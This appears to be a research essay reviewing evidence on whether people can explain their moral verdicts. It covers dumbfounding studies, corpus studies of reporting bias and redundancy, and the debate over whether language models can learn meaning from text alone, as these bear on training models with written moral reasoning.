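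Nisbett and Wilson's example closest to morality comes from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. People who overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure are less likely to help when more people are listening. Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. A participant who explained why he didn't help would therefore have left out one of the causes.

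These results don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence because it sounded silly. The student whose mother used Tide may have been right that this was the main reason he thought of it, even if he wouldn't have thought of it without the word pair. Critics have added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one related experiment found that people had some access to them.

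Nisbett and Wilson argue that people report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and seems plausible. The harm from brushing one's teeth with detergent is noticeable, and it is a plausible reason to reject advice to do so. Their theory therefore gives no particular reason to distrust a person who says she rejected the advice because it would make somebody ill, though it implies that she would say this whether or not she had observed her own reasoning.

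### Moral dumbfounding

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, looked for moral judgments that people would keep after running out of reasons for them. The study has been very influential, although it involved only about 30 students at the University of Virginia. They never published it in a peer-reviewed journal, but Lund University's psychology department issued it as a 29-page report.

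The best-known story in these experiments is about an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody in them is harmed. For comparison, they used the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife.

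The interviewer asked students whether the act was all right and why, then argued against their reasons. If a student mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could answer that the couple in the story had used contraception. The interviewer also argued that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

Björklund and colleagues judged dumbfounding by several signs, including looking confused, dropping one argument after another, declaring that the act was "just wrong", and admitting to having no explanation. Students made the fewest unsupported declarations that an act was wrong about Heinz, and significantly more about the siblings, Julie and Mark. At the start, 20 percent said that what the siblings did was all right, and by the end 32 percent did. The 68 percent who still disapproved are an upper limit on dumbfounding, since some of them may have had a reason.

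In a 2005 interview with The Believer magazine, Haidt said that some students were clearly puzzled and a little flustered when they couldn't explain their judgments, while others calmly said that they couldn't explain why and that it was just wrong. He took this to mean that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are separate processes.

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) built the social intuitionist model around that separation. Haidt defines an intuition as a moral judgment that appears in consciousness together with a feeling for or against, without any awareness of having gone through steps. The person then looks for arguments to support her verdict, much as a lawyer does for a client, and offers them to other people. If they change their minds, it is mostly because her arguments triggered new intuitions in them, though sometimes they simply follow what their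 friends think. Haidt allows that people can also reason their way to a verdict, or change their own intuition by imagining somebody else's position, but he thinks this happens less often.

If Haidt is right, a collection of stated moral reasons mainly records how people defend their verdicts to each other, though it still contains plenty of information about what they find persuasive. Haidt's model doesn't imply that intuitions are arbitrary, because a fast reaction may be sensitive to harm even when the person isn't aware of any reasoning steps.

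### Whether dumbfounded people really lack reasons

All of this assumes that the students accepted that nobody would be harmed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable they found parts of the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83 on average. The claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer scored about 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20. Someone who doesn't believe that the siblings' actions were harmless has an ordinary reason to disapprove.

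Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 students and added a check at the end. Twenty-one disapproved. Nineteen of them heard the counterargument, which ended with the claim that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. The disapproving students' average number of reasons fell from about two to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong, so by the usual signs most of the group was dumbfounded.

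But when the researchers asked what the students believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer asked 17 of them why they had withdrawn reasons they evidently still held, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have. Some couldn't explain why they had withdrawn them. Most said they had felt pressed to drop the reasons, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as though no harm were possible.

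Bare declarations also contained more than the original study reported. Six students began with remarks such as "It's immoral". When the interviewer asked them to go on, all six appealed to a rule, for example that incest is inherently wrong and that this was incest. Whether such an appeal counts as a reason is partly a philosophical question, but it at least classifies the act and applies a norm to it, which is about as much as most rules of thumb do.

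For their last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks and looked for anyone who had no reason of either kind. Fourteen students qualified by believing both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if somebody gets hurt. Four of these had said that the act wasn't all right. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept his verdict and couldn't reconcile it with his other answers. He was 1.9 percent of the full sample, but a less negligible 1 in 14 of the students who qualified.

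The students may have disapproved first and expected harm because they disapproved. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in many cases, but reply that the expectation was sincere, so the students did have a reason. That seems to answer the claim that people have no reasons at all, but it leaves open whether the reason produced the judgment.

Cillian McHugh, a psychologist at the University of Limerick, has led most of the later attempts to measure dumbfounding. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) tested a computer version of the task. After reading counterarguments, participants choose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with the act, it is wrong and they can give a valid reason, or it is wrong but they can't think of a reason. Only the last answer counts as an admission of dumbfounding. In the revised version of the task,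 20 percent of college students and 16 percent of an online sample chose it. Also counting unsupported declarations in the written answers raised the rates to 32 and 24 percent.

McHugh's group also objected to the way Royzman and colleagues excluded people, because a student who agrees with a reason on a questionnaire may never have thought of it before. In the doctoral thesis *“It's wrong but I can't explain why!”*, McHugh (2018) found that people don't reliably state the reasons that might govern their judgments and don't apply moral principles consistently across contexts. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Just wrong?* that half of the exclusions under Royzman's criteria were mistaken, compared with fewer than one in ten under their own. Some dumbfounding remained under their criteria.

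*Just wrong?* took the task outside Western countries for the first time, with 165 students at a university in Luoyang, China, and further samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa. Because the meaning of "it's just wrong" is disputed, the researchers counted only explicit admissions of having no reason as dumbfounding. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, which quote the results, they found dumbfounding in all three samples. The story about eating human flesh produced most of it in China. In the other two samples, most of it came from the trolley problem, in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In Western samples, the story about the siblings usually produces the most dumbfounding.

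The trolley result is odd because anybody could give the pushed man's death as a reason. Perhaps participants thought of it but felt that saving five people was an adequate answer to it. If so, some people who tick "I can't think of a reason" mean that they have no reason left after considering the counterarguments.

McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong by doing so repeatedly, often without discussing why. They expect dumbfounding to be most common for taboos, which people condemn reliably but seldom talk about. They give the example of a Scottish parliamentary committee that took less than a minute in January 2016 to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without addressing the petition's arguments. The committee members may well have had reasons, but someone reading the public record wouldn't find them.

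McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that people can become less likely to give reasons when another task occupies part of their attention. According to the lecture notes, however, the results for the siblings' story were inconclusive. A tired or hurried person may therefore fail to give a reason that she could have found with more time.

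### Principles that people follow and can't state

In the dumbfounding studies, nobody knew what had actually produced the verdicts. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, dealt with this by first showing that a principle affected people's judgments and only then asking for an explanation. They tested three principles:

- Action: harm that somebody causes by acting is worse than equal harm that he allows by doing nothing.
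- Intention: harm that somebody intends as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm that he foresees as a side effect.
- Contact: harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than equal harm without contact.

The scenarios came in 18 pairs, six for each principle, and the two scenarios in a pair differed in only one respect. In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. Jeff does not pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, so comparing him with Evan tests the action principle. Frank pushes the man with his hands, so comparing him with Evan tests the contact principle. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Evan and Dennis both pull a lever that leads to a man's death, but only Evan needs the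 man to be hit to save the five.

The 332 participants took the test online and rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the expected direction for all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 17. The researchers then showed participants, side by side, the scenarios from up to five pairs they had rated in line with a principle, and asked them to justify why they had rated the two differently. This produced 526 usable justifications. A justification counted as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings, even if it wasn't the difference the researchers had in mind.

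| What the participant wrote | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A reason that didn't fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| That they were unsure or couldn't explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| That there was no moral difference after all | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| That they had made a mistake, or facts that weren't in the scenario | 10% | 29% | 32% |

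The percentages in a column add up to more than 100 because some justifications fell into more than one category. The figures for reasons that didn't fit are the least certain because the two coders often disagreed about which answers belonged in that category.

Most participants could say that acting is worse than letting something happen. Fewer than a third could sufficiently justify judgments that followed the intention principle, even with both scenarios in front of them, which differed in only one way. Participants could usually identify physical contact as a factor, but they were reluctant to accept that it should matter morally. People can therefore describe what influenced their judgment and still reject it as a reason, so a written explanation that includes only the reasons they endorse would leave it out.

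The intention principle had fairly small effects on the ratings, so some participants may have rated a pair in line with it by chance and had nothing to explain. When Cushman and colleagues accounted for the size of each pair's effect, the differences between the principles remained. The 81 percent also needs some caution, since the researchers point out that people may have worked out the action principle only when they had to justify themselves.

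In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) examined the intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. Their participants were about 5,000 people from 120 countries, though most came from English-speaking ones. In the most tightly matched pair of cases, Ned can throw a switch that sends a train into a man, whose body will stop it before it reaches five others. Oscar can throw a switch that sends the train into a heavy object, but a man is standing in front of the object. Fifty-six percent judged Ned's act permissible, and 72 percent judged Oscar's permissible. As far as the researchers could tell from their sample, the pattern held across age, education and religion. Most participants failed to give a justification that could account for their judgments.

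The gap of 16 percentage points is modest, and many people would presumably give the same answer about both men. But those who do respond to the difference are following a rule that most of them can't state when asked. The rule is easy to write down, and philosophers have discussed it at length, so a model trained on their work has seen it stated. Text can therefore contain a principle that most of the people who follow it can't state.

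### Asking annotators for their reasons

These experiments don't show what share of ordinary moral verdicts people can explain, because the researchers looked for hard cases. The siblings' story removes the most familiar objection, and the trolley scenarios depend on details that rarely come up in life. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, argues that dumbfounding may be much rarer for ordinary harms than for disgusting acts, since people find it easier to justify anger than disgust. Annotators can probably explain the detergent and diary verdicts easily, but one who has to explain why Ned's act is worse than Oscar's is much more likely to write a reason that had no part in her verdict.

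If a form requires a reason for every item, readers of the dataset can't tell which reasons are guesses. An annotator who doesn't know her reason will still write something like "killing is wrong". Cushman's participants were free to write that they didn't know, and for the intention principle more than a fifth expressed this kind of uncertainty. Lists of ready-made reasons cause a similar problem. Somebody who picks "sanctity" from a menu of moral foundations may be choosing the most respectable option, which is McHugh's objection to counting reasons that people merely endorse. Instructions can also affect the answers. Royzman's students withdrew reasons they still believed after the interviewer implied that those reasons didn't count. Asking for reasons can even change the decision, and in some experiments it made people choose worse.

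Agreement between annotators is weak evidence that they have reported the real reasons for their judgments. The students who had read about the messy crib and those who hadn't described its effect in nearly the same way, and both groups were wrong. Two annotators who both cite care may share only a theory about why people object to things.

Collecting further verdicts from the same person would be more informative. Suppose an annotator says Frank mustn't push the man because it is wrong to kill one person to save five. The researcher can then ask her about Dennis, who also kills one to save five. If she thinks Dennis acted permissibly, her stated reason doesn't account for her own judgments, and training a model on both answers would give it a reason that applies in one case and fails in the other. A written qualification might reconcile the two answers, but she may not be able to supply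 it.

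## Corpus studies of what written text leaves out

When an annotator can't explain her own verdict, someone else may have written the explanation down, so the reasoning available to a language model depends on what all the writers of its training text chose to include. Researchers have counted how often people state some kinds of facts in writing, mostly facts much simpler than moral ones.

### Murders and breaths

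Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often text mentions them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) found that "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed" in their web data, although people breathe thousands of times a day and hardly anyone commits murder.

They took their main counts from a Google collection, gathered around 2006, that lists short word sequences from about a trillion words of web text and how often each occurred. They looked up actions in the past tense, and body parts as the word after "his", "her", "my" or "your". They also used KNEXT, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may hug a person". KNEXT had collected 73 million different claims from newspapers, books, blogs and Wikipedia.

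| Word or phrase | Occurrences in web text | Times KNEXT learned the claim |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |
| head | 18,907,427 | 1,004,300 |
| spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |

The two columns rank murder and breathing differently. KNEXT extracted more claims about breathing, partly because it discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. The famous comparison therefore depends on the counting method, though even KNEXT's ratio of about 2.4 breaths per murder is far below the real one. Word counts are also crude, because "breathed" includes uses like "breathed a sigh of relief" and fictional murders count as much as real ones.

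Gordon and Van Durme illustrated the bias with transport accidents in the United States in 2006, for which they had real frequencies. They didn't try to measure it in general, because such figures are seldom available for other events. Motorcyclists crashed once every 122,209 miles and aeroplanes once every 80 million miles, yet web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough, since web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries.

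Gordon and Van Durme explain reporting bias partly by Grice's maxim of quantity. Writers skip what readers already know, so they mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one. (Colour has since become a common test of how language models handle this bias.) But people also report unsurprising things when they care about them. An article about a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed, even though that fires destroy homes surprises nobody, but it probably won't mention the chipmunks, because people care less about them.

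These two tendencies conflict for moral matters. The harm from detergent is obvious, but it is important enough for printed warnings. Small courtesies are both expected and unimportant, so text should record them worst. Someone might write an angry post about a guest who never said thank you, but is unlikely to write about the guests who did.

Gordon and Van Durme also suggest that people never state some knowledge because it is innate or because they learn it by handling things before they can speak. Their examples are that a solid object can't be in two places at once and that people do things for reasons, such as avoiding suffering. Liu and colleagues similarly claim that people learn some links from experience and not from language alone. Gordon and Van Durme's suggestion is a hypothesis, however, and the word counts don't test it.

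The counts show that text underreports some things rather than omitting them entirely. KNEXT found almost a million mentions of eyes and fewer than 1,600 of spleens, but those few mentions are still plenty for learning that people have spleens. In an earlier evaluation of 480 KNEXT claims, people judged claims that the program had learned two or more times to be more acceptable than claims it had learned only once. Further repetitions made little difference. A program that treats frequency in text as frequency in the world will badly overestimate how common murder is, but it can still learn facts that people rarely write down.

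Writers also reveal what they take for granted without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" shows that the speaker has two legs and expects nobody to find this remarkable. In another of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, Sally crashes her car into a tree "but wasn't hurt", and the "but" implies that people in crashes often are hurt. Moral expectations should show up in the same way. "He read her diary, but she didn't mind" implies that people usually do mind, and somebody who apologises for not ringing before a visit reveals a norm she might never have thought to state.

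### How often people talk about morality

People talk about morality less than they think. When psychologists asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. The same psychologists then analysed recordings from 542 people who had carried an app that recorded short snippets of sound at random, several times an hour. At least three trained annotators read each of the 50,961 transcripts, and they found moral content in 4.7 percent. A language model that the researchers had trained on about 7,000 hand-labelled posts classified 2.2 percent of 111,886 private Facebook posts as having moral content.

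The gap between the estimates and the recordings may come partly from their different units. Participants estimated a share of conversations, while the recordings were short snippets. An hour-long conversation touches on morality if it contains one moral remark, but most snippets from that hour would contain none. The people recorded also weren't typical. They came from four groups that had joined other studies: adults on a meditation course, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated, and older people in Arizona.

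The annotators' labels are only weak evidence of how often people give a moral verdict without a reason. Of the 4.7 percent, 3.9 points came from snippets that the annotators could connect with a moral foundation such as care or fairness, and 0.8 points came from snippets with only general words like "wrong" or "bad". The larger share doesn't show that people usually say more than "that's wrong", because a snippet can touch on care without giving a verdict, as in "she nursed him for years", or give a verdict without a reason, as in "that was cruel".

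These percentages are low, but a model's training text is enormous. If web text contained moral language at the same rate as those Facebook posts, a trillion words would still include about 20 billion words of moral posts. The rarity of moral talk therefore doesn't show that a model has too little to learn from. The argument of Liu and colleagues depends more on how much of that talk consists of reasons.

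### How often a verdict comes with a reason

The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole is an obvious place to look, because people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters customarily explain their verdicts. According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), commenters who judge the case must include one of five tags: the poster is at fault, the poster isn't, everyone is, nobody is, or more information is needed. After 18 hours, a program labels the post with the tag from the highest-scored comment.

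*Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos, 2022) reports more than 800,000 labelled posts and 30 million labelled comments from the forum. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) examined a sample of about 1.26 million comments on 7,500 much-discussed posts and found that 57 percent of the comments took the poster's side.

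Researchers who use the forum generally assume that commenters give reasons. *Morality in the mundane* (2023) treats a comment as a verdict plus the reasoning for it, and uses a program that predicts the verdict and then extracts the parts of the comment that determined it. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) rates commenters' certainty on a four-point scale, and the descriptions of the two highest points both mention that the commenter justifies the verdict. But the top point also allows for strong words such as "absolutely" or "WTF", so a commenter who wrote only "absolutely not the asshole" might well get that rating.

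Stagkos Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos offer another indirect clue. They trained a program that predicts with 86 percent accuracy which verdict a comment supports. Comments therefore seem to contain plenty of evidence about the verdict, but an insult aimed at the poster would help the program predict it as much as a reason would.

Direct counts of how often people give a reason with a moral verdict are hard to find, both for this forum and for ordinary conversation. One difficulty is deciding what counts as giving a reason. Suppose a commenter writes "not the asshole, he read your diary". She has repeated a fact from the post and left out the norm about privacy. Researchers could record this as either a stated reason or an inference with its main step missing. The same problem arises in speech, where "that's awful" usually follows a story that has already supplied the action and often the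 consequence.

Counts of how often parents state reasons to young children would be especially useful. A four-year-old doesn't yet have much of the common ground that adults rely on, so if speakers leave out reasons because listeners can supply them, parents should say things like "we don't hit, it hurts" to a child much more often than to each other. If they leave out the reasons with children too, shared knowledge can't be the whole explanation, and a child would have to learn the reasons some other way.

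Without such a count, the first premise in the argument for written steps has weaker support than its wording suggests. It rests on theories of conversation, word counts about other subjects, and the ordinary experience of hearing people say "that's awful" without explaining why. This evidence makes it likely that people often omit their reasons, but "often" could mean half the time or nearly always. The premise may well be false on r/AmItheAsshole.

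The forum is also a skewed source. People post there when they have quarrelled with someone or doubt whether they acted rightly, so it has many posts about weddings, inheritances and flatmates, but nobody asks about obvious wrongs such as poisoning a neighbour.

### What a missing sentence can reveal

Text may still contain evidence of the reasons writers leave out. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a version of this for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the reverse. Someone who has just written that she has two cats is unlikely to add that she has a cat, and a learner who notices that people avoid this continuation has learned something about what the sentences mean.

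The proof assumes writers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it, much like the speakers in rational speech act models. They gain nothing by telling a reader something that already follows from what they wrote. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, and let p(x$) be the probability that it consists of x alone, where $ marks the end. According to the theorem, x entails y if and only if

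p(xy) ÷ p(x$) = p(yy) ÷ p(y$)

The right-hand side compares how often writers repeat y with how often they stop after saying it once. Repeating y tells the reader nothing new, so this ratio depends only on how much effort y takes. The left-hand side makes the same comparison for y after x. If the two ratios are equal, y also tells the reader nothing new after x.

Suppose a collection of texts by such writers contains these invented counts:

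| First sentence | Text ends there | "I have a cat" comes next | "I have two cats" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat" | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| "I have two cats" | 50 | 5 | 5 |

In the test of whether "two cats" entails "a cat", the left-hand ratio is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 and the right-hand ratio is 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1. The ratios match, so "two cats" entails "a cat". In the reverse test, the left-hand ratio is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4 and the right-hand ratio is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. These differ because somebody who has heard about only one cat learns something from hearing about a second. Researchers usually subtract the logarithm of the right-hand ratio from the logarithm of the left-hand one, which gives a score of 0 for the first pair and log 4, or about 1.4, for the second.

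If this worked for moral inferences, leaving steps out would do much less harm. When writers never add "and that hurt the dog" after "he kicked the dog", the omission would be evidence that the addition is redundant. A model could then recover the step from the texts as a whole, even though none of them states it.

Moral steps are rarely entailments, though, since extra facts can overturn them, as in the chemotherapy case. Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general result, which covers any relation between sentence meanings that makes some difference to what people write. But the proof shows only that a method of extracting the relation exists, without providing one, and the method might be impossible to compute.

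The amount of text required is another obstacle. A learner that only counted sentences, as in the table, would need about 10 billion of them to apply the test to four-word sentences, which is roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. For ten-word sentences it would need about ten million times as much. These estimates multiply the requirement by 21 for each extra word. A language model should need less data because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on p(yy), the probability that somebody says the same thing twice in a row. Merrill and colleagues doubted that models would estimate this well, because such repetitions are so rare that training does little to correct errors on them.

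They tried the test on an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances. Simulated writers who behaved as the theory assumes produced up to 10 million texts, and a simple model learned from these texts by tracking sequences of three utterances. The model's scores were on average much closer to 0 for entailed pairs than for others. They later published a correction because a second sentence that nearly contradicts the first can sometimes pass the test too.

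### How much redundancy people actually write

Real writers turned out to be less economical than the theory assumes. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to models trained on human text, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had already labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second. The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, though far from perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Entailed pairs scored higher than the others, which means that the models treated a sentence as more likely when it was entailed by the one before.

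The results were similar without contradictions, so contradictions don't explain this finding. On these collections, models that were better at predicting text also did better on the reversed test. So next-token prediction seems to teach models something about what follows from what, without labels. The original direction still worked for some constructions. After "I saw James", for example, people have little reason to write "I saw James or Olivia".

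To see why the test was reversed, Merrill and colleagues took runs of six consecutive sentences from six sources and looked for cases where the sixth followed from the first five. Two automatic classifiers had to agree on each case, and the researchers then removed mistakes by hand.

| Source | Sentences that followed from the previous five |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
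| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

These rates are far higher than they would be if writers always avoided redundancy. Merrill and colleagues assumed that every redundant sentence has an alternative of the same length that carries at least 10 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A writer who followed the theory would then choose the redundant sentence at most once in e¹⁰ times, or about once in 22,000. In Wikipedia, about one sentence in 420 was redundant. The real rates may be higher, since requiring both classifiers to agree probably excluded some genuine cases.

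About 44 percent of the redundant sentences were repetitions. One reviewer complained about a lemon in his beer and then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. A reviewer at an oyster bar wrote that the oysters were watery, lacked substance and tasted of salt water instead of the sea, then added that he was fairly disappointed in them, which any reader could have guessed.

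Merrill and colleagues considered two reasons for this redundancy. Writers might repeat themselves in case the reader misses something, but a version of the test that allowed for this still gave reversed scores. Or they might give both an explanation and its conclusion because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. A model of writers who reason this way could produce the reversed scores, but it doesn't yet specify what makes an explanation helpful or fully account for the constructions that follow the original theory. The reversal might also come partly from the language models estimating the probabilities badly, but the hand-checked counts of redundant sentences don't depend on those estimates.

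People leave out much that is obvious, but they also write down conclusions that readers could have drawn. These habits are compatible because writers tend to omit different parts of an argument from the ones they repeat. In one Wikipedia passage from the 2024 study, the author argues that an extinct animal, *Glaucosaurus*, was very likely an edaphosaur, because known sphenacodonts were carnivores, apart from certain therapsids, and it was neither a carnivore nor a therapsid. Although this is about as explicit as ordinary prose gets, the argument works only if the animal had to be either an edaphosaur or a sphenacodont. The author left that premise unstated, much as Aristotle's speaker left out the crown at Olympia. A moral argument in a newspaper column may likewise describe the act, the harm and the verdict in detail but never state that causing such harm is wrong.

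Writers probably explain their reasoning most often when they can't count on agreement or shared knowledge. Yahoo! Answers, where people ask strangers for help, had more than three times Wikipedia's rate of redundant sentences. Multi-News had the highest rate, but it is a dataset for summarising several articles at once, so some of its redundancy may come from overlapping reports. Stated reasoning is probably also common in court judgments, textbooks and family quarrels, but the six sources included none of these, so the counts can't confirm it.

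Adding missing steps to training text would therefore help most in cases that are neither disputed nor dangerous enough to attract warnings, such as small courtesies. Proposals to restore the writer's missing thoughts to ordinary web pages are also most useful for these cases.

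## Learning from language without the usual experience: people and models

Writers seldom mention that bananas are yellow, because most readers have seen one. A reader who has never seen a banana may never learn its colour, or may work it out from other things people write. The argument for written moral steps assumes that a learner without physical and social experience will similarly fail to learn what writers leave unstated. One way to check this is to look at people who lack some of the usual experience, and at models, which lack all of it.

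### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that text alone isn't enough. They call any observable piece of language a form, whether it is a sound, a mark on paper or a byte in a file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with a wish about an actual window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

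The argument itself is short:

1. Meaning relates forms to something that isn't language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives forms and nothing else.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation has no way to learn which things on the other side belong to it.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

To illustrate their argument, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing messages to each other through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often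 wrote in similar conversations. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, its answer, "You're not going to get away with this!", offered no useful advice either.

Bender and Koller also imagine developers training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, then asking it to run a program. They agree that this would be unfair, and say the unfairness is their point, because the training data never showed what the programs do. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output that a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

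That condition seems too strict. A model that predicts a unit test has to predict the expected output, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. Predicting pages about poisoning can teach it about detergent in the same way.

Bender and Koller also cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German from it. Infants who played with a Mandarin speaker learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but infants who were given recordings didn't. Toddlers learn a new word more easily when they and the speaker are paying attention to the same thing. These findings are good evidence that children need other people to start learning language, but weaker evidence about what people can learn from language afterwards. Older children and adults learn a great deal from books.

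If the octopus argument is right, it also counts against the proposed remedy of writing out the steps. A sentence such as "detergent irritates the mouth, and making people ill goes against care" is more form, so a learner that can't get meaning from text can't get it from that sentence either. Bender and Koller make an exception for datasets that explicitly label how pieces of text are related, for example by marking one sentence as entailed by another, because such labels may carry information beyond pure form. A moral dataset that marks replies with "agree" or "disagree" would seem to qualify too, whether or not it includes reasons. The argument is therefore not a reason to prefer written steps to verdicts alone.

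### Replies to the argument

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, points out that the thought experiment implies some test would eventually expose a learner trained on form, but doesn't specify which abilities the learner would lack. In 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears. The essay replies that recalling the National Park Service's advice is different from dealing with a new emergency, and that Bender and Koller meant the scenarios as illustrations. That defence is fair, but it makes the argument less useful for deciding what a model can learn about detergent or diaries, because that depends on the particular ability.

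Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step. People can use "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although neither has an object they could point to. The meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend much on what stamps look like. Somebody could make them of glass, or sell them only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because a sender pays for them so that a letter gets delivered. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. Text contains many such relations because people who have the concepts wrote it.

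They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced the movements. Their example from machine learning is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often leaves room for one in exactly the right place, with parts of the protein arranged around it. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers have to test models to find out whether text reveals as much about human concepts. They also accept that physical experience would enrich a model's concepts, and that models lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words, a gap that matters more for pragmatic inference than for the concept of a postage stamp.

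Moral words fit this account fairly well. A person who knows that rudeness gives offence, calls for an apology and depends on who is speaking to whom knows most of what there is to know about the word "rude", though she would still need to learn what counts as rude at a particular dinner table.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words need a connection to the world but deny that each speaker has to supply it. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats this to a friend. His claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but he still refers to Peano. He can do this without having met Peano or knowing anything true and substantial about him, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. If ants happened to trace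 the same sentence in the sand, they would refer to nobody. A model trained on text gets words with the same history as Luke's, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the model's words to refer, though they don't claim to have proved that models belong to the community.

Luke's example also shows that referring to something doesn't require accurate beliefs about it. A model could refer to detergent in this way and still believe that it is good for teeth. The case for writing out moral steps concerns what models know and infer, so this reply to the octopus argument doesn't settle it.

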